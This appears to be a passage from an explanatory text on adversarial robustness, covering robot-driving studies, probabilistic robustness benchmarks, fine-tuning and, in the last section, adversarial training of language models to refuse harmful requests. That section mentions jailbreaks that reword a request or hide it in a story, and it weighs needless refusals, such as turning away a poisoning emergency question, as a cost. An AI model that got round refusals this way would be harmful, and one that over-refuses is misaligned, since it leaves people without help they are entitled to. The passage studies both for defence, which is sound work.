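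A later study, *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* by Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022), tested larger networks, vision transformers and newer training methods. It covered 456 models and three tasks, including steering a simulated car. Most standard networks completed all 200 test drives in summer and winter conditions without leaving the road, but no network trained with a large attack budget could drive safely. Adversarial training, which targets tiny pixel changes, also made the networks worse in conditions absent from the training data, especially autumn.

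Lechner and colleagues conclude that adversarial training's harm to ordinary accuracy still outweighs its benefit, but one of their gesture results suggests the opposite. The table compares the largest vision transformer, trained in two ways, with the standard network that was most accurate on new images. Adversarial weight perturbation adds worst-case noise to the weights as well as the images.

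| Network and training | Accuracy on new images | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, standard | 94.1% | 0.8% |
| Large transformer, standard | 85.9% | 20.8% |
| Large transformer, adversarial with weight perturbation | 88.9% | 89.7% |

Robust training did not reduce the large transformer's accuracy, and the three-point gain is within the variation between runs. Compared with the small transformer, the robustly trained large one is 5.2 points less accurate but 89 points more robust. By the break-even formula, that trade would be worthwhile if more than about 5.5% of the robot's images were attacks and all errors were equally harmful. A household robot probably faces far fewer attacks, but a single collision could do much more harm than a missed gesture.

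### Perturbations outside the training set

If training on small perturbations taught a network to recognise objects as people do, it should also help against other changes that leave the object recognisable. Gilmer and colleagues tested this on Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, which kept 89.3% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks. Gilmer's team left the digit and its immediate surroundings alone and changed the background pixels by any amount. The digits were still easy to read, but the network's accuracy fell to 0%.

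An even cruder attack drew a straight line across the image at a random angle. It needed no knowledge of the network and found an error after a median of six attempts. Both attacks go far beyond the budget of 0.3, so they don't contradict the original claim, but they count against the hope that solving the toy problem would solve harder ones. The network's first layer had learned to ignore faint changes to dark pixels, which does not protect it against a bright line.

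Training against several norms at once, as Maini, Wong and Kolter did, protects against more kinds of change to the input, but an attacker can still use a kind that the training didn't cover.

### Allowing a small share of errors

Robustness carries over much better to random noise. Many systems face noise rather than an attacker, and for them it may be enough that errors are rare. Probabilistic robustness measures the chance that a classifier is right about a randomly perturbed input:

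PR(x) = probability that f(x + δ) = y, with δ drawn at random within the budget.

A model can have almost perfect probabilistic robustness but no adversarial robustness. In the earlier linear CIFAR-10 example, random noise of size 8/255 almost never changes the classification of an image with a margin of 0.5, but an attack of the same size always does.

Training for probabilistic robustness replaces the maximum in adversarial training with a gentler summary R of the losses under random perturbations:

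min over θ of E[ R( L(f(x + δ), y) ) ].

If R is the average, this amounts to training on noisy images. R can also be the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of the worst few per cent of losses. As that percentage shrinks towards zero, CVaR approaches the maximum loss and the objective approaches that of adversarial training.

*Probabilistic Robustness for Free?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares 13 training methods in a benchmark of 222 models. It scores each model by how often it stays correct when noise is added to images it classified correctly without noise, so that a model gets no credit for giving the same wrong answer with noise. Users also care about the images a model gets wrong without noise, so the last two columns below multiply the scores by clean accuracy. This gives the approximate share of all test images classified correctly with noise. The results are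 for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with uniform noise of up to 0.03 (about 8/255) or 0.12 per colour value.

| Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Stays correct, 0.03 | Stays correct, 0.12 | Correct overall, 0.03 | Correct overall, 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.9% | 0.0% | 97.6% | 47.1% | 92.6% | 44.6% |
| Uniform noise | 94.2% | 0.0% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 93.3% | 66.4% |
| CVaR | 89.9% | about 0% | 98.7% | 68.3% | 88.7% | 61.4% |
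| PGD | 83.8% | 46.3% | 99.6% | 94.9% | 83.5% | 79.5% |
| AT-PR | 86.4% | 44.0% | 99.7% | 95.5% | 86.1% | 82.4% |

AT-PR is a hybrid that runs several attacks on each image and trains on the adversarial example with the largest surrounding region of errors. It took 160 seconds per epoch, compared with 30 for PGD and 3 for training on noise.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training provides probabilistic robustness "for free", and suggest that there may be little practical need for separate methods. PGD training beats training on noise by their own score, but its lower clean accuracy more than cancels this advantage when the noise is mild. At that level, PGD training gets 83.5% of all images right, compared with 93.3% for training on uniform noise. At the higher noise level, PGD training does much better than training on uniform noise, but training on Gaussian noise matches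 it, with about 79.6% of all images correct and 93.3% clean accuracy. Training on noise therefore looks like the better choice for a system that faces only noise.

It is a poor choice against an attacker, as the AutoAttack column shows. An attacker who can keep guessing will find rare errors even without gradients. If 1% of the permitted perturbations cause an error, random guessing finds one after 100 attempts on average.

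### Models that start from someone else's weights

Few organisations now train an image classifier from scratch. Most fine-tune a network that someone else has trained on a large dataset, which means training it further on a smaller dataset for their own task. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025), Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues tracked how robustness changes during this process. They took a vision transformer trained on 14 million images and attacked it repeatedly as they fine-tuned it, using PGD with a budget of only 1/255.

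On Caltech-256, a set of photographs in 256 classes, clean accuracy reached about 90% within 1,000 training steps. Robust accuracy peaked at about 25% after 400 steps and then fell to about 10%. Li and colleagues suggest that the network first adapts the features it already has and later learns fragile ones specific to the new task. This fits the account of Ilyas and colleagues, although the experiment didn't identify the features.

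The trade-off between clean and robust accuracy also depends on how much of the network is updated. Li and colleagues plotted the best combinations of the two that each method reached during training and measured the area under each curve. On CIFAR-10, updating only the constants added in each layer gave an area of 0.21, compared with 0.11 for updating every weight and 0.06 for updating only the final layer. On harder tasks, such as telling bird species apart, small trainable modules inserted between the existing layers did best.

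Their theoretical explanation is less convincing than the measurements. They calculate that, in a linear model, full fine-tuning lets a classifier reach 99% accuracy using weaker features. But the calculation treats the original and added weights as if they applied to independent features. When both apply to the same features, full fine-tuning in this model just doubles every weight, which changes no predictions.

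Robustness to ordinary changes in the data followed a different pattern. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned the network on one style of picture, such as clip art, and tested it on others, accuracy on those other styles rose along with ordinary accuracy and then levelled off. Like the driving experiments, this suggests that robustness to attacks and robustness to new conditions are largely separate problems. None of the networks in the study had adversarial training, so it remains unclear how much robustness an adversarially trained network would keep after fine-tuning.

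### Language models

The usual limits on how far an attacker may change an input fit language models badly. A language model reads text as tokens (words or word pieces), and there is nothing between two tokens for a small gradient step to reach. The number of changed tokens also doesn't measure how much the meaning has changed. Adding "not" to a sentence can reverse its meaning, and a paraphrase can replace every word while asking for the same thing. Someone trying to get harmful instructions from a chatbot can also use any prompt that produces a useful answer.

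One way to apply adversarial training anyway is to perturb the model's internal numbers instead of its text. The first layer turns each token into a vector, and later layers turn those vectors into others. If h stands for the vectors at some layer, training can minimise

E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(h + δ), refusal) ] + λ · E[ ordinary loss on harmless requests ].

The first average is over harmful requests. PGD works here because h is continuous. It searches for a small shift in the vectors that makes the model comply, and the update then makes the model more likely to refuse despite that shift. The second term is meant to keep the model useful, much as the clean loss in TRADES protects clean accuracy.

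Shifting a prompt's embedding vectors by at most ε during training avoids a slow search through possible prompts, but ε no longer describes anything an attacker does. Many of the shifted vectors correspond to no text, so training may make the model less useful in order to defend against inputs that nobody can type. A prompt that rewords the request or hides it in a story may also move the vectors much further than ε. Perturbing a later layer may help if the earlier layers already give different wordings of a request similar vectors. In either case, the defence should be judged by whether attacks written as text still succeed, rather than by its robustness to shifts in the vectors.

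The loss of clean accuracy can also take the form of needless refusals. A model that has learned to refuse too readily may turn down a question about how a poison works from someone whose child has swallowed it. Suppose one request in a thousand is an attack that would otherwise succeed, and training stops 90% of these. If a needless refusal does as much harm as a successful attack, the training is worthwhile only if it makes the model refuse fewer than about one in 1,100 ordinary requests. If a successful attack does 100 times as much harm, the training is worthwhile as long as the model refuses no more than about 9% of them.
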